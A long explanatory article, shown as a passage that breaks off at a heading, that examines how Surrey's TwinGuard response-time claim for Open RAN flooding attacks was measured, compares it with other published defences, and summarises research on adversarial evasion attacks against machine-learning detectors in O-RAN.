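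To predict an attack, a system would have to give a warning before the first attack message, using only earlier data. The forecasting xApp in *LiQSS* also uses only earlier data, taking a fixed window of past measurements to estimate the values that follow shortly after. Ordinary load can reasonably be forecast because much of it follows daily habits, but an attacker chooses when to start. An xApp that behaves normally for months and then floods the controller may leave no earlier trace in the telemetry. Prediction is possible only if the attacker does something detectable beforehand, such as sending a few trial requests.

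It is much easier to predict the outage once the attack has started. In the earlier example of a controller whose queue fills in 0.47 seconds, the backlog grows by 43 messages every 10 milliseconds. After two reports, an agent could calculate that the queue will overflow in about 0.45 seconds and step in before any messages are lost. It would have predicted the damage but not the attack, and that may be all an operator needs. This is probably what Surrey means, since its announcement also describes shutting down attacks "before they cause disruption".

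*Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) lists what researchers need in order to validate a twin-based defence against flooding: labelled attacks, a specific countermeasure, counts of detections and false alarms, the time until the countermeasure takes effect, and the amount of legitimate traffic lost. To show that a system predicts attacks, they would also need to record how long each warning came before the first attack message, and how many warnings were not followed by an attack.

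## What did the TwinGuard tests measure?

Surrey's figure of under 100 milliseconds covers tests in two software-only environments. The significance of that result depends on what the test networks left out, when timing began, and how TwinGuard treated legitimate activity.

### Two networks without radio waves

One test environment simulated an Open RAN with several cells, like a group of masts working together. A handover flood needs at least two cells, because a handover moves a phone from one cell to another. The University of Surrey did not name the simulator or say how many cells and phones it included. The team now plans to move to "larger, multi-cell environments", so this one was probably small.

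The university describes the other environment as a "fully virtual 5G core network", built with OpenAirInterface and controlled through FlexRIC. This wording is slightly confusing because FlexRIC controls base stations, not core networks, so the environment must have included something that acted as a base station. OpenAirInterface offers software versions of the phone, the base station and the core, all of which run on ordinary computers. According to *Driving Innovation in 6G Wireless Technologies* (2024), an overview of the OpenAirInterface project, FlexRIC combines a near-real-time controller, an agent that handles the base station's end of E2, and a toolkit for writing xApps. It also includes programs that imitate the base station's end of E2, according to OpenAirInterface's *OAI OAM* page. A researcher could use these to flood the controller with subscription requests without running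 a full base station.

OpenAirInterface also has a simulator that replaces the radio hardware. It sends signal samples between the phone and base station programs over a network link, which removes what OpenAirInterface calls "over the air unpredictable perturbations". Surrey did not state whether the team used it. If they did, the response times should be interpreted carefully, because the simulator can run faster or slower than a real network, depending on the processor, according to OpenAirInterface's 2026 documentation. At half speed, a defence that responds within 100 milliseconds of simulated time has had up to 200 milliseconds of real time to compute.

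It is also unclear whether the team ran both attacks in both environments. Surrey says that TwinGuard blocked attacks "across both environments" and that these "included" the two floods. The software's limits suggest that each attack was tested in only one. A 2025 copy of the radio simulator's documentation still listed support for several base stations, intended for handover tests, as a planned feature. Another OpenAirInterface guide, from early 2025, lists the parts of O-RAN's standard for controlling base stations that the software had implemented. The only control action listed changes how the base station maps a phone's data flows onto radio connections, which would not stop a handover. The team could have added the missing functions, but the simpler guess is that they tested handover flooding in the multi-cell simulation and subscription flooding on FlexRIC.

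Neither environment had antennas, shop-bought phones or a commercial vendor's base station. Real radio signals fade and interfere, and phones of different makes behave differently, so a real network produces messier telemetry than a simulated one. If all the programs ran on one computer, the tests also left out the delay of sending messages between sites.

### 100 milliseconds or 10?

Gupta's faster figure, under 10 milliseconds, is compatible with the headline one, since anything under 10 milliseconds is also under 100. But a university that had measured complete responses of under 10 milliseconds would hardly have opened its announcement with a figure ten times slower. Gupta was probably talking about something narrower, and there are several candidates:

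- **Part of the response.** The 10 milliseconds might cover only the processing, from the arrival of a measurement to the agent's command.
- **One of the attacks.** Subscription floods may be quicker to stop, because a defence can count the requests inside the controller without waiting for base station reports.
- **One of the environments.** TwinGuard may have been faster in one, with 100 milliseconds as a limit that held in both.
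- **A typical response.** The average could be under 10 milliseconds and the slowest under 100.
- **A design goal.** Gupta was describing the purpose of the design, and did not tie the figure to a particular test.

The 10-millisecond figure seems most likely to be processing time, because engineers often quote that separately and the value is plausible. The announcement gives no starting point for either figure, so this remains uncertain.

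i-HLS, a security trade publication, describes TwinGuard's advantage as a shorter time "between detection and response". On that reading, the measured time would start only when the system recognised the attack. But Surrey's own phrase, "detected and blocked", suggests that the 100 milliseconds include detection.

### Where the milliseconds go

A complete response has several steps, and the measured time can change by a factor of ten depending on which ones are counted. The table shows one attack on an imaginary defence, with invented figures. Base stations report every 20 milliseconds, the attack begins halfway between two reports, and the agent waits for three reports before it acts.

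| Step | Duration | Time since first attack message |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first report that includes the attack | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Wait for two more reports, to confirm the surge | 40 ms | 50 ms |
| Transfer of the third report to the xApp | 1 ms | 51 ms |
| Twin update | 3 ms | 54 ms |
| Agent's decision | 2 ms | 56 ms |
| Command arrives and takes effect | 3 ms | 59 ms |
| Wait for a report that covers only the time after the command | 32 ms | 91 ms |

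The developers of this defence could truthfully report a response time of 9 milliseconds (from the third report to the countermeasure), 59 milliseconds (from the first attack message to the countermeasure) or 91 milliseconds (until the telemetry confirms that the flood has stopped). Both "under 10 milliseconds" and "under 100 milliseconds" could therefore describe the same test.

Data transfer takes up little of the total time, at least in a laboratory. FlexRIC's documentation gives a figure of less than 0.2 milliseconds on a modern computer, and *Driving Innovation in 6G Wireless Technologies* gives a looser limit of 1 millisecond from base station to xApp. Updating a twin and making an agent's decision can take much longer, depending on the size of the models.

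Sending a command involves several steps. *Immersive Volumetric Video Playback* (2026) describes an xApp on FlexRIC that uses reinforcement learning to share out radio capacity for 3D video. When this xApp sends a command, the controller's E2 software checks it and passes it to the base station, and the xApp then receives an acknowledgement or a failure message. A response time measured only up to the acknowledgement would be too short, because the network measurements change later. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI decision-making in network control, treats the acknowledgement and the change in measurements as separate milestones.

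Waiting for telemetry is often the slowest part of responding to an attack. Suppose reports come every 100 milliseconds and an attack is equally likely to begin at any moment between reports. The wait for the next report is between 0 and 100 milliseconds, and 50 on average. If the remaining steps take 20 milliseconds, the average response takes 70, which is under a tenth of a second. But one attack in five would take more than 100 milliseconds to stop, and the slowest response would take 120. A team that started timing when the report arrived would leave out the wait and measure 20 milliseconds for every attack.

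With reports every 10 milliseconds, the same system would take 25 milliseconds on average and 30 at most. Surrey's twin updates every few milliseconds, so its telemetry may be at least that frequent. But the university did not give the reporting interval, and a twin can also estimate the network's state between reports.

### Why averages mislead

Engineers often describe slow responses with percentiles. A 95th percentile of 115 milliseconds, for example, means that 95% of responses take 115 milliseconds or less. The slowest 1% take longer than the 99th percentile.

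These slow cases matter most for a defence against flooding. If a defence stops 95 of 100 attacks in 20 milliseconds and the other five in 400, the average is 39 milliseconds and the 95th percentile is 20. Only the 99th percentile, at 400 milliseconds, shows the delay. A storm of connection requests that disables a base station in about 150 milliseconds, as in the emulated test described earlier, would succeed against this defence five times in 100. An attacker who tried 20 times, with an independent 5% chance each time, would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

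In practice, the slow responses are unlikely to be spread evenly. They will tend to come when the controller is busiest, such as during a flood.

Yu and Kim (2026), in *Performance Analysis of an AI-Based IDS xApp for Cyberattack Anomaly Detection*, show how to report such times properly. They put four kinds of neural network behind a security xApp, ran the controller on a virtual machine with six virtual processors, and measured the average, 95th-percentile and 99th-percentile times. For each load they made five warm-up runs and then 100 timed ones. They specified that timing starts when the xApp packages its data for the neural network and stops when the answer comes back, so it includes communication between the two programs but not the wait for telemetry or any countermeasure.

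Delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of records the xApp submitted at once. With 80,000 records, two of the smaller networks took about 600 milliseconds and a third took about 850. The fourth network, a transformer (the design behind most chatbots), ran out of resources at around 20,000 records and stopped.

Yu and Kim chose a smaller network with steadier times over the transformer, although the transformer had a lower average on data from the central unit. It averaged 180 milliseconds there, against about 280 for the two fastest of the smaller networks. This was probably partly because it never got through the heaviest loads, which raised the other networks' averages. On radio data from the distributed unit, the transformer's times ranged from near zero to more than 800 milliseconds. The 99th percentiles Yu and Kim report are rough, because with 100 runs they depend on the one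 or two slowest.

Surrey's figure of "under 100 milliseconds" could be an average, a percentile or the slowest response in the tests. It would be a strong result if it were the slowest of thousands of runs, but an average of ten runs would not show how often TwinGuard responds too late.

### What else would a reader need?

Speed alone cannot show that a defence works. A program that blocked every xApp as soon as it sent a request would stop all subscription floods in far less than 100 milliseconds, but it would also make the controller useless. The table lists the information needed to judge TwinGuard's result and how much of it Surrey included in its announcement.

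| Information | In Surrey's announcement |
|---|---|
| Detection rate (the share of attacks that TwinGuard caught) | No figure |
| False alarms | No figure |
| Number of test runs, and how much the times varied | Only the upper limit of 100 ms |
| Comparison with other systems | No test results; a general remark that systems based on known attack patterns can struggle with new threats |
| Service kept for legitimate users | No measurement; a statement that the AI can stop attacks "before they cause disruption" |
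| Attacks absent from training | Two attacks named, without stating whether the agent had trained on them |
| An attacker who adapts to the defence | A description of the threat, but no test |

Press releases rarely include such details. Gupta and colleagues may report some of them in their paper, although its six pages leave little room for all seven. The announced result shows that TwinGuard can respond quickly to two kinds of flood in software test networks, but not how often it responds correctly.

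Detection rates should be reported separately for each attack. In Yu and Kim's tests on central unit data, the transformer had the highest overall F1 score, 0.96, but scored only 0.09 on probes, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. TwinGuard could likewise detect one flood much better than the other, and a combined figure would hide the difference.

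False alarms may also change when a system moves to a new environment. One of Yu and Kim's networks, an autoencoder, learns to reproduce its input and raises an alarm when the reproduction is poor. On radio data, 97% of its alarms were correct in the training environment, but only 85% were correct after Yu and Kim installed it on the controller, even though they had readjusted its alarm threshold there. Separate results for Surrey's two environments would show whether TwinGuard has a similar weakness.

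The simplest comparison would be with no defence. The Surrey team could run the subscription flood that crashed FlexRIC in tests by Klement and colleagues, first with TwinGuard off and then with it on, and record whether FlexRIC crashed. They could also compare TwinGuard with a fixed limit on each xApp's requests, to see whether the twin and the learning agent add anything to such a simple rule.

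Blocking an attack does not always restore good service. Yu and Kim cite an earlier defence, SliceX, that isolated flooding devices and cut the longest delay during an attack from more than 7 seconds to about 2.3 seconds. Many users would still notice a delay that long.

Tests on familiar attacks can overstate how well a system works. Yu and Kim trained and tested their networks on parts of the same public dataset. For the radio data, they found that the time at which each record was made was among the most important inputs. A network might therefore have learned when the dataset's creators ran their attacks, as well as what an attack looks like. A fairer test would leave a whole type of attack out of training and then test the system on it. For TwinGuard, the team could train the agent only on handover floods and then test it on subscription floods.

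Response time is measured from the start of an attack, which an adaptive attacker can make hard to identify. If a malicious xApp raises its request rate by 1% a minute, the rate doubles in about 70 minutes, and no single request marks the start. A better measure for an attack like that would be how far the rate had risen, and how much service users had lost, by the time the defence responded.

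## How do other defences against the same attacks compare?

In its announcement, the University of Surrey presents TwinGuard's response in under a tenth of a second as notably fast. It also warns that security systems that look for known attack patterns "can struggle to deal with new or rapidly changing threats", so future networks will have to learn behaviour instead of watching for fixed warning signs.

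Other published defences give a rough check on both points. Most tackle the storm of connection requests, which the University of Surrey did not list among TwinGuard's tests. RadioShield also covers handovers. None targets subscription floods, so for that attack it is more useful to compare TwinGuard with simple limits that an operator could set.

### Counting unfinished connections

Three Ericsson researchers in France published a very simple detector in April 2025, seven months before TwinGuard's conference. It is an xApp on FlexRIC that counts three kinds of message over a sliding window of 625 milliseconds: connection requests from phones, replies from the base station, and confirmations from phones. A jump in requests shows that something unusual is happening. Two ratios then separate an attack from a crowd:

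R₁ = confirmations ÷ requests

R₂ = confirmations ÷ replies

When a crowd arrives, the base station runs out of places and R₁ drops. But phones that get a reply still confirm, so R₂ stays close to 1. A malicious device never confirms, so both ratios fall. The threshold for each is 0.5.

Over 20 attacks on a simulated radio link, the detector raised the alarm after about 90 milliseconds on average. This can be shorter than the detector's window because the ratios can fall before attack traffic fills it. The attacker sent 132 requests a second, so about 12 had arrived by then, enough to take all but four of the base station's 16 places.

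The more phones are already connected to a cell, the less time a defence has to act. *RRC Signaling Storm Detection in O-RAN* gives a model in which a base station with room for N phones, n of them already connected, fills up in (N − n) ÷ r seconds when an attacker sends r requests a second. With no phones connected, the model predicts 0.12 seconds, and the measured time was 0.15. With eight connected, it predicts 0.06 seconds, and the measured time was 0.08. A detector that needs 90 milliseconds is therefore too late in a half-full cell of this size, as is any defence that takes a tenth of a second. A commercial base station has room for more phones and would take longer to fill.

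The detector raises an alarm but doesn't block attacks. It raised no alarms during simulated normal traffic, but the team did not publish a false alarm rate. They simulated background traffic by adding random numbers to the xApp's counters.

A fixed threshold also detects attacks more slowly in a busy cell, because the ratio falls below 0.5 only when fake requests outnumber completed ones. If 30 phones had just connected properly, this attacker would need about 0.23 seconds to push the ratio below 0.5. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, replaces the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to traffic. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare peaks. On traffic recorded in operators' networks, with attacks added from a model, accuracy, the share of alarms that were right and the share of attacks caught all stayed above 93%.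 But detection took 2.72 seconds on average, 30 times as long as before. The new tests included milder attacks, which take longer to show, so the adjustable threshold may not be the only cause.

### StormShield: blocking a device that keeps changing its name

StormShield, by Giustini and colleagues at Northeastern University and Sapienza University of Rome, comes closest to TwinGuard's headline figure. It uses the same two ratios and adds a way to stop the attacker.

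Because the attacker's temporary identifier keeps changing, StormShield recognises the device by a fingerprint made of two radio measurements: the strength of the signal, and the timing advance, a correction that depends on the device's distance from the antenna. The defence works in three steps:

1. The xApp looks for more than three requests in a 100-millisecond window, with both ratios below 0.25.
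2. A clustering algorithm groups recent requests with similar fingerprints. If one group accounts for a large share of the requests, they probably come from one device.
3. The base station rejects new requests that match that group's average fingerprint. Each block expires after a time, which grows if the attacker persists.

The team chose most of the thresholds by hand, and nothing in the system needs training on past attacks.

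The StormShield tests used real radio transmissions, with a laboratory radio in one set-up and a commercial Foxconn radio unit in the other. StormShield took an average of 91 milliseconds to detect and block one attacker, and 122 milliseconds for two. Without it, the base station filled up in 326 and 312 milliseconds respectively. The 106.5-millisecond response time in the paper's abstract is the midpoint of 91 and 122. Timing starts with the attack and includes the countermeasure, so the measurement is more complete than any Surrey has announced.

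StormShield stopped every attack by a single stationary device. It missed one run in 12 with two attackers and one in 12 with a moving attacker. It raised no false alarms in runs without an attack, but during attacks it locked out the one legitimate phone in 17% to 25% of runs, because the phone's fingerprint resembled the attacker's. Giustini and colleagues count these lockouts separately from false alarms, although the phone's owner loses service either way.

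Small changes to StormShield's settings had large effects. When the team counted signal strengths as a match if they differed by up to 10 units instead of 4, StormShield locked out the phone in 71% of runs. Raising the limit from three requests per window to ten made it miss 71% of attacks, because the attacker sent about 46 requests a second, which is fewer than five per window.

With its chosen settings, StormShield would probably miss the attack in Abou Hasna and El Falou's experiments, which filled the base station with only about 25 requests a second. That is two or three requests in each of StormShield's windows, which is within the limit of three. Lowering the limit to one would catch the attack, but with that setting StormShield raised a false alarm in 14% of runs without an attack.

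### A shorter deadline instead of a block

In August 2026, Abou Hasna and El Falou, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, put their own defence inside the base station's connection software, which avoids the trip over E2 to the controller and back. The defence is triggered by the Ericsson ratio R₂, again with a threshold of 0.5.

The base station then sorts half-open connections by timing advance, and so by distance. It treats the most crowded distance band as suspicious and clears its half-open connections. New requests from that band get 100 milliseconds to finish instead of the usual 5 seconds. At 25 requests a second, the attacker can hold only two or three places at a time. With the usual deadline, it could hold about 125 if the base station had that many.

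A legitimate phone in the same band has a tighter deadline but can still connect. The test phone connected on its first or second attempt during an attack. The design is sensible because mistakes are hard to avoid and each one inconveniences the user very little.

Abou Hasna and El Falou published neither a response time nor a false alarm rate. They also assume that the attacker stays in one location. Several devices at different distances would spread their requests over several bands, but the defence restricts only one. A single faster device, sending Ericsson's 132 requests a second, would hold about 13 of the 16 places that OpenAirInterface allows by default, despite the short deadline.

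### Moving the defence out of the controller

A phone waits only 8 to 64 milliseconds for a reply to its connection request, so Rouili and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, conclude that a defence on the near-real-time controller cannot reliably protect urgent services. They put their defence, RAID, in a programmable network switch on the midhaul, between the distributed units and the central unit. An attack spread over many cells may look harmless at each distributed unit and become visible only where the traffic comes together.

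RAID uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether traffic is malicious. It takes six statistics as input, such as packet size and the gaps between packets. Decision trees suit a switch because they require little more than comparisons and table look-ups.

The team compared RAID with a classifier running on an ordinary server, in a pipeline that imitated the controller.

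| Packets per second | RAID, median time | RAID, accuracy | Imitation controller, median time | Imitation controller, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.4 microseconds | 94.7% | 15.3 ms | 95.2% |
| 30,000 | 3.4 microseconds | 94.6% | 63.9 ms | 95.3% |
| 50,000 | 3.4 microseconds | 94.5% | 176 ms | 82.4% |

At the heaviest load, the slowest 0.1% of the imitation controller's decisions took about 800 milliseconds or more. A defence on the controller can therefore become slow and inaccurate during the flood it is meant to stop. These loads are extreme, though, because even 10,000 requests a second would require about 76 attackers at Ericsson's rate, and Rouili and colleagues used a traffic generator.

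The 3.4 microseconds reported for RAID is probably processing time. The paper describes it as the time from the first packet of a flow to its classification, but RAID normally waits for six packets before it settles on a classification. At 50,000 packets a second, packets arrive 20 microseconds apart on average, so six would take at least 100 microseconds unless they came in a tight burst. Even with that wait, RAID would be far faster than an xApp.

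RAID's weak point is that it cannot tell which phone sent a request. It identifies flows by network addresses and ports, and can trace them back only as far as a distributed unit. Because it drops whole flows, it also blocks any requests from legitimate phones in the same flow, a loss the paper does not measure. With an accuracy of 94.5%, RAID misclassifies about one case in 18, and the paper does not report false alarms and missed attacks separately.

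RadioShield, from Abed Zadeh and colleagues, runs even closer to the phones, in the distributed unit. Its best classifier, which also uses decision trees, was 99.4% accurate at spotting an attack from radio measurements and 99.5% accurate at telling normal traffic, reconnection storms and handover storms apart. Each classification takes microseconds, and according to the paper's abstract, RadioShield will halt a storm "microseconds after it originates". But the blocking part is still future work, and each sample summarises a full second of radio data, so up to a second may pass before the classifier has anything to classify.

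A program with 99.4% accuracy can also raise many false alarms if it makes a decision every second. The published results imply false alarms in about 0.65% of normal seconds, which would be about 23 an hour in every cell.

RadioShield is the only one of these systems relevant to TwinGuard's handover attack, but it doesn't solve the hardest part of the problem, which is telling whether someone caused a surge in handovers. Its category of handover storms deliberately includes harmless surges, such as those from a high-speed train. The test storm was also quite gentle, because the researchers switched one distributed unit off or on only every one to two minutes for half an hour, so most seconds contained no handover. If they labelled the whole half-hour as an attack, the classifier may partly have learned what the network looks like with one unit missing.

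### Would a simple limit stop a subscription flood?

Connection requests are hard to limit because they come from devices that have not yet identified themselves. Subscription requests are easier to limit because they come from xApps that the operator installed, so the controller can count each xApp's requests and refuse the excess. Neither of the controllers that Klement and colleagues flooded limited requests this way.

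A limit on the request rate would probably stop a crude flood within the first few messages, without a twin or learning. But the operator would also need to cap the number of active subscriptions per xApp. An xApp limited to one request a second could still hold 3,600 subscriptions after an hour, and at FlexRIC's default interval of 10 milliseconds, those would require 360,000 reports a second.

A third limit would have to cover each base station, because ten xApps could each stay within their own allowance and together exceed what it can handle. In the attack that Liu and colleagues describe, multiple xApps send requests during the few seconds the base station takes to process earlier ones.

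Permissions can reduce the damage a malicious xApp does by letting it subscribe only to certain measurements from certain base stations. The xApp can still repeat a permitted request thousands of times, so permissions do not replace a limit on the number of requests. The signature check in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* does not replace that limit either, because repeated valid requests could pass it.

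A tight limit would also slow recovery after a base station restarts, because all its xApps need to subscribe again at once. Allowing a short burst after a restart would mostly solve this, although an attacker who could trigger restarts might exploit that allowance.

This reasoning is based on how the attack works, not on an experiment, so an operator would want to test it. But it suggests that stopping subscription flooding does little to show the value of reinforcement learning. A more interesting test would be an xApp that stays within its limits but requests the most resource-intensive reports it can when the controller is busiest.

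### A language model as a detector

FedLLMGuard, from the University of Portsmouth, combines a large language model, which looks for patterns in network data, with federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Finextra (2025) credits the framework to a PhD student working with the university's Artificial Intelligence and Data Centre. According to Gaur's *AI-Driven Cyber Defense Framework*, FedLLMGuard reached 98.64% accuracy and responded to threats in 0.0113 seconds.

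FedLLMGuard's 11.3 milliseconds is roughly a ninth of TwinGuard's 100-millisecond limit, but the two figures may not be comparable. The 11.3 milliseconds may well be the time the model needs to classify one piece of data. FedLLMGuard is a general intrusion detector for 5G, and Gaur does not mention forced handovers, E2 or any countermeasure. Gaur also reports that the system withstood stealthy attacks and poisoned training data, but gives no figures for either.

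*Efficient Federated Intrusion Detection in 5G ecosystem using optimized BERT-based model* (2024) describes an earlier detector that used this combination. It is based on BERT, an early language model, and its developers made it small and fast and tested it in both central and federated form.

### Where rules suffice, and where learning may help

Simple rules have worked well against the storm of connection requests. The Ericsson detector and StormShield use counts and ratios, and both reacted in about a tenth of a second. To fill the cell, an attacker must take places faster than the base station frees them. If the base station has N places, n connected phones, and clears a half-open connection after T seconds, the attacker needs more than (N − n) ÷ T requests a second. For the 90-place base station that Abou Hasna and El Falou tested, with its 5-second limit, this threshold is 18 requests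 a second with no phones connected and 10 with 40 connected. A rule that uses this threshold can ignore slower storms, since they cannot fill the cell. StormShield instead uses a fixed limit of three requests per window, which is why the slower attacker could stay below it.

Forced handovers are harder to catch with rules, because they leave no unfinished connections to count and can look like the handovers of a trainload of passengers. A detector has to tell them apart by some combination of signals, such as which phones moved, in what order, and what the radio conditions were. RadioShield offers some evidence that learning helps here. Abed Zadeh and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable methods, to distinguish the two storms and normal traffic, and it was right 82.7% of the time. The best classifier was right 99.5% of the time on the same radio data.

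A random forest might also do better than a fixed threshold against slow or disguised attacks. Attackers can get around any fixed threshold by varying the rate and timing of their requests, as Rouili and colleagues argue. But a trained random forest is also a large set of thresholds, chosen from data and then fixed until someone retrains it, so attackers can look for gaps in those too. *Beyond Static Thresholds* shows that a detector can adapt to changing traffic using statistics alone, though more slowly.

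Surrey's warning about new threats is a fair criticism of systems that only match known patterns, but it doesn't show that learned systems cope better. The developers of RAID and RadioShield report no tests on attack types absent from training, and Surrey has announced none for TwinGuard.

### Why the times do not form a ranking

A response time of a tenth of a second looks normal for a defence on the near-real-time controller. Ericsson's detector, which used three counters and two thresholds, was already slightly faster, although it did not block attacks. StormShield was nearly as fast and blocked attackers over real radio. TwinGuard may still be the fastest defence against the two attacks it targets, but none of these other systems has a published response time for either one.

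The times in the table below cover different parts of the process. For example, RAID's 3.4 microseconds and StormShield's 91 milliseconds don't cover the same steps, and StormShield's time would be much shorter if it were counted from when the last measurement arrived. The equipment also differs. A simulated radio link does not lose messages the way a real one does, and a switch chip does a few simple operations much faster than a server does complicated ones. Each attack also leaves a different amount of time to respond. StormShield's response in 122 milliseconds was early enough because its attackers needed about 0.3 seconds to fill the base station, but against Ericsson's attacker it would have left less than 30 milliseconds.

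| Defence | Attack | Where it runs | Test | Published time | What the time covers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinGuard, University of Surrey | Handover and subscription floods | Not stated | Software only | Under 100 ms | Detection and blocking, starting point not stated | No figure |
| *RRC Signaling Storm Detection in O-RAN* | Connection requests | xApp | Simulated radio | 90 ms | Start of attack to detection | None in simulated normal traffic, no rate |
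| *Beyond Static Thresholds* | Connection requests | Not stated | Recorded traffic, modelled attacks | 2.72 s | Detection | Under 7% of alarms |
| StormShield, Giustini and colleagues | Connection requests | xApp | Real radio | 91 ms, or 122 ms with two attackers | Start of attack to blocking | None without an attack; phone locked out in 17–25% of attacks |
| Abou Hasna and El Falou | Connection requests | Base station software | Real radio | No figure | – | No figure |
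| RAID, Rouili and colleagues | Connection requests | Switch on the midhaul | Mostly generated traffic | 3.4 microseconds | Probably processing only | Not separated from missed attacks |
| RadioShield, Abed Zadeh and colleagues | Reconnections and handovers | Distributed unit | Real radio | Microseconds | Classification of a one-second sample | Under 1% of alarms |
| FedLLMGuard, Gaur | General 5G threats | Several sites | Not stated | 11.3 ms | Not stated | No figure |

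## How can the defence itself be attacked?

A summary of the TwinGuard story on Ground News, a website that gathers coverage from many outlets, includes a warning that relying on automated models creates new ways to attack, so people should stay in control. The summary names no experts and reads like a translation. Web searches did not turn up the original article, and the University of Surrey's announcement contains no such warning, so it can't be attributed to the TwinGuard team.

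The warning is still worth taking seriously because researchers have repeatedly fooled AI models that help run Open RAN networks. Searches found no published attack on TwinGuard itself. The experiments below targeted other models, of which only the jammer detectors are defences.

Anyone able to launch the floods in Surrey's tests is also well placed to attack the model that guards against them. A malicious xApp that launches a subscription flood may share a database with the defence, and a compromised distributed unit that forces handovers also supplies telemetry.

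### How small changes fool a model

An evasion attack changes what a trained model receives so that it gives a wrong answer. If f(x) is the model's answer for a set of measurements x, the attacker looks for a change δ (delta) such that:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size the attacker allows, usually to avoid notice.

Many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. For example, a hypothetical detector might multiply each of 60 measurements by a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, add the results and raise an alarm if the total is above zero. During a flood the total is 2. An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.1, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces it by 60 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3, to −1, so the detector raises no alarm. If the detector used only 20 measurements, the same shift would lower a total of 2 to 1, and the alarm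 would still sound.

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, tried this on a small network with real radio transmissions. They attacked an xApp that detects whether someone is jamming a phone's signal. If the xApp detects a jammer, the base station adapts its coding to the poor conditions. Otherwise, the base station uses the fastest setting available. One version of the xApp classified spectrograms, pictures of a signal's strength by time and frequency. The other used four telemetry measurements from each of 15 time windows, 60 inputs in total.

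The team then added a malicious xApp to the same controller. It could rewrite the database that supplied the detector's data, and the attacker knew every detail of the detector's neural network. With ε at 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% on spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% on telemetry. The paper's abstract gives these as drops of up to 100% and 96.3%. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time, so an accuracy near zero means the attacker was effectively choosing the answer. The base station kept its fastest setting while the jammer was on, so more data arrived with errors and the phone's upload rate fell.

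The attack worked better on spectrograms, probably because each one has 16,384 pixels to alter, compared with 60 telemetry values. The same arithmetic applies to the invented detector on a smaller scale.

The telemetry version was vulnerable even though its whole cycle took only about 56 milliseconds, because the malicious xApp only had to rewrite each record before the detector read it. A crude attack that calculated its changes in one step reduced the upload rate slightly more than a refined one that took five steps. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the extra time the five steps needed.

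### An attacker who cannot see inside

Few attackers would know a defence's neural network in such detail. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) therefore attacked the same kind of jammer detector using only its inputs and outputs. They trained a copy to produce the same outputs, worked out how to fool the copy, and used the result against the original.

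Timing was a bigger obstacle here. Calculating a separate change for each spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with one copy and 4 seconds with a larger one, so the attack would have missed 64.5% and 87.5% of spectrograms. The team avoided this delay by calculating in advance a single fixed change that fools the model on most inputs. Adding it to new data takes almost no time, so a fast control loop gives little protection.

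The table shows the detector's accuracy under this fixed change, for copies with five different designs. DenseNet, MobileNet and ResNet are standard image-recognition networks.

| Design of the copy | Agreement with the detector | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the detector | 98.9% | 90.2% | 60.3% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 98.8% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
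| MobileNet | 82.8% | 96.9% | 84.7% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.0% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 96.3% | 89.5% | 76.4% |

With large changes to the input, an attacker who guessed the wrong design could do almost as much harm as one who guessed right. With small changes, the detector held up better. It was still right at least 90% of the time at ε = 0.1, the setting at which the 2024 attack almost always succeeded. A closer copy of the detector did not always produce a stronger attack. ResNet agreed with the detector on 98.8% of inputs but produced a weaker attack than a single-layer network that agreed on only 62.3%.

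Gajjar and colleagues also attacked a program on the slower, non-real-time controller that saves power rather than defending the network. It switches extra cells on and off according to how busy they are. The researchers trained and tested it on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network. At the largest setting, their best copy produced the exact wrong decision they wanted 69% of the time, and any wrong decision 90% of the time. On a network emulator, they switched off two of six extra cells at peak hours. Those cells' users moved to an already busy cell, and data rates dropped sharply.

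### Does retraining help?

Chiejina and colleagues protected their detector with distillation, in which one neural network learns from another's answers. The first network, the teacher, gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature. Suppose the teacher scores "jammer" at 4 and "no jammer" at 0. The probabilities are 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 60% and 40% at a temperature of 10. The second network, the student, learns mostly from these softer probabilities, which carry more information about how close each example is to the dividing line between the two answers. The student should then react less sharply to small changes in its input.

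In the 2024 tests, distillation restored accuracy to 96% on spectrograms and 98.3% on telemetry. It clearly beat adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled altered examples to the training data.

That order was reversed in the 2025 study. Gajjar and colleagues measured the average distance between original and altered spectrograms. Their figures imply that the attack needed a distance of about 0.19 to succeed against the unprotected detector, 0.24 against distillation and 0.35 against adversarial training, so distillation made the attack only slightly harder. They suggest that distillation failed because it hides information in the protected model that an attacker needs, but their attacker calculated the changes on a copy.

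The two teams also set up adversarial training very differently. Chiejina and colleagues trained on examples with changes of a single size (ε = 0.02), then tested against changes up to five times as large. Gajjar and colleagues used seven sizes, from 0.02 to 0.5, and made 10,500 altered examples from 1,500 originals. This difference probably explains much of why adversarial training worked better for Gajjar and colleagues.

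Attacks that need such large changes may be easy to catch. Chiejina and colleagues found that a person could see the changes to a spectrogram when ε was only 0.03. A program that checks whether data look plausible before the detector uses them might therefore stop many of these attacks. Gajjar and colleagues leave such checks to future work, along with attacks on anomaly detectors and on reinforcement learning, the two methods that TwinGuard combines.

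### From classifiers to a learning agent

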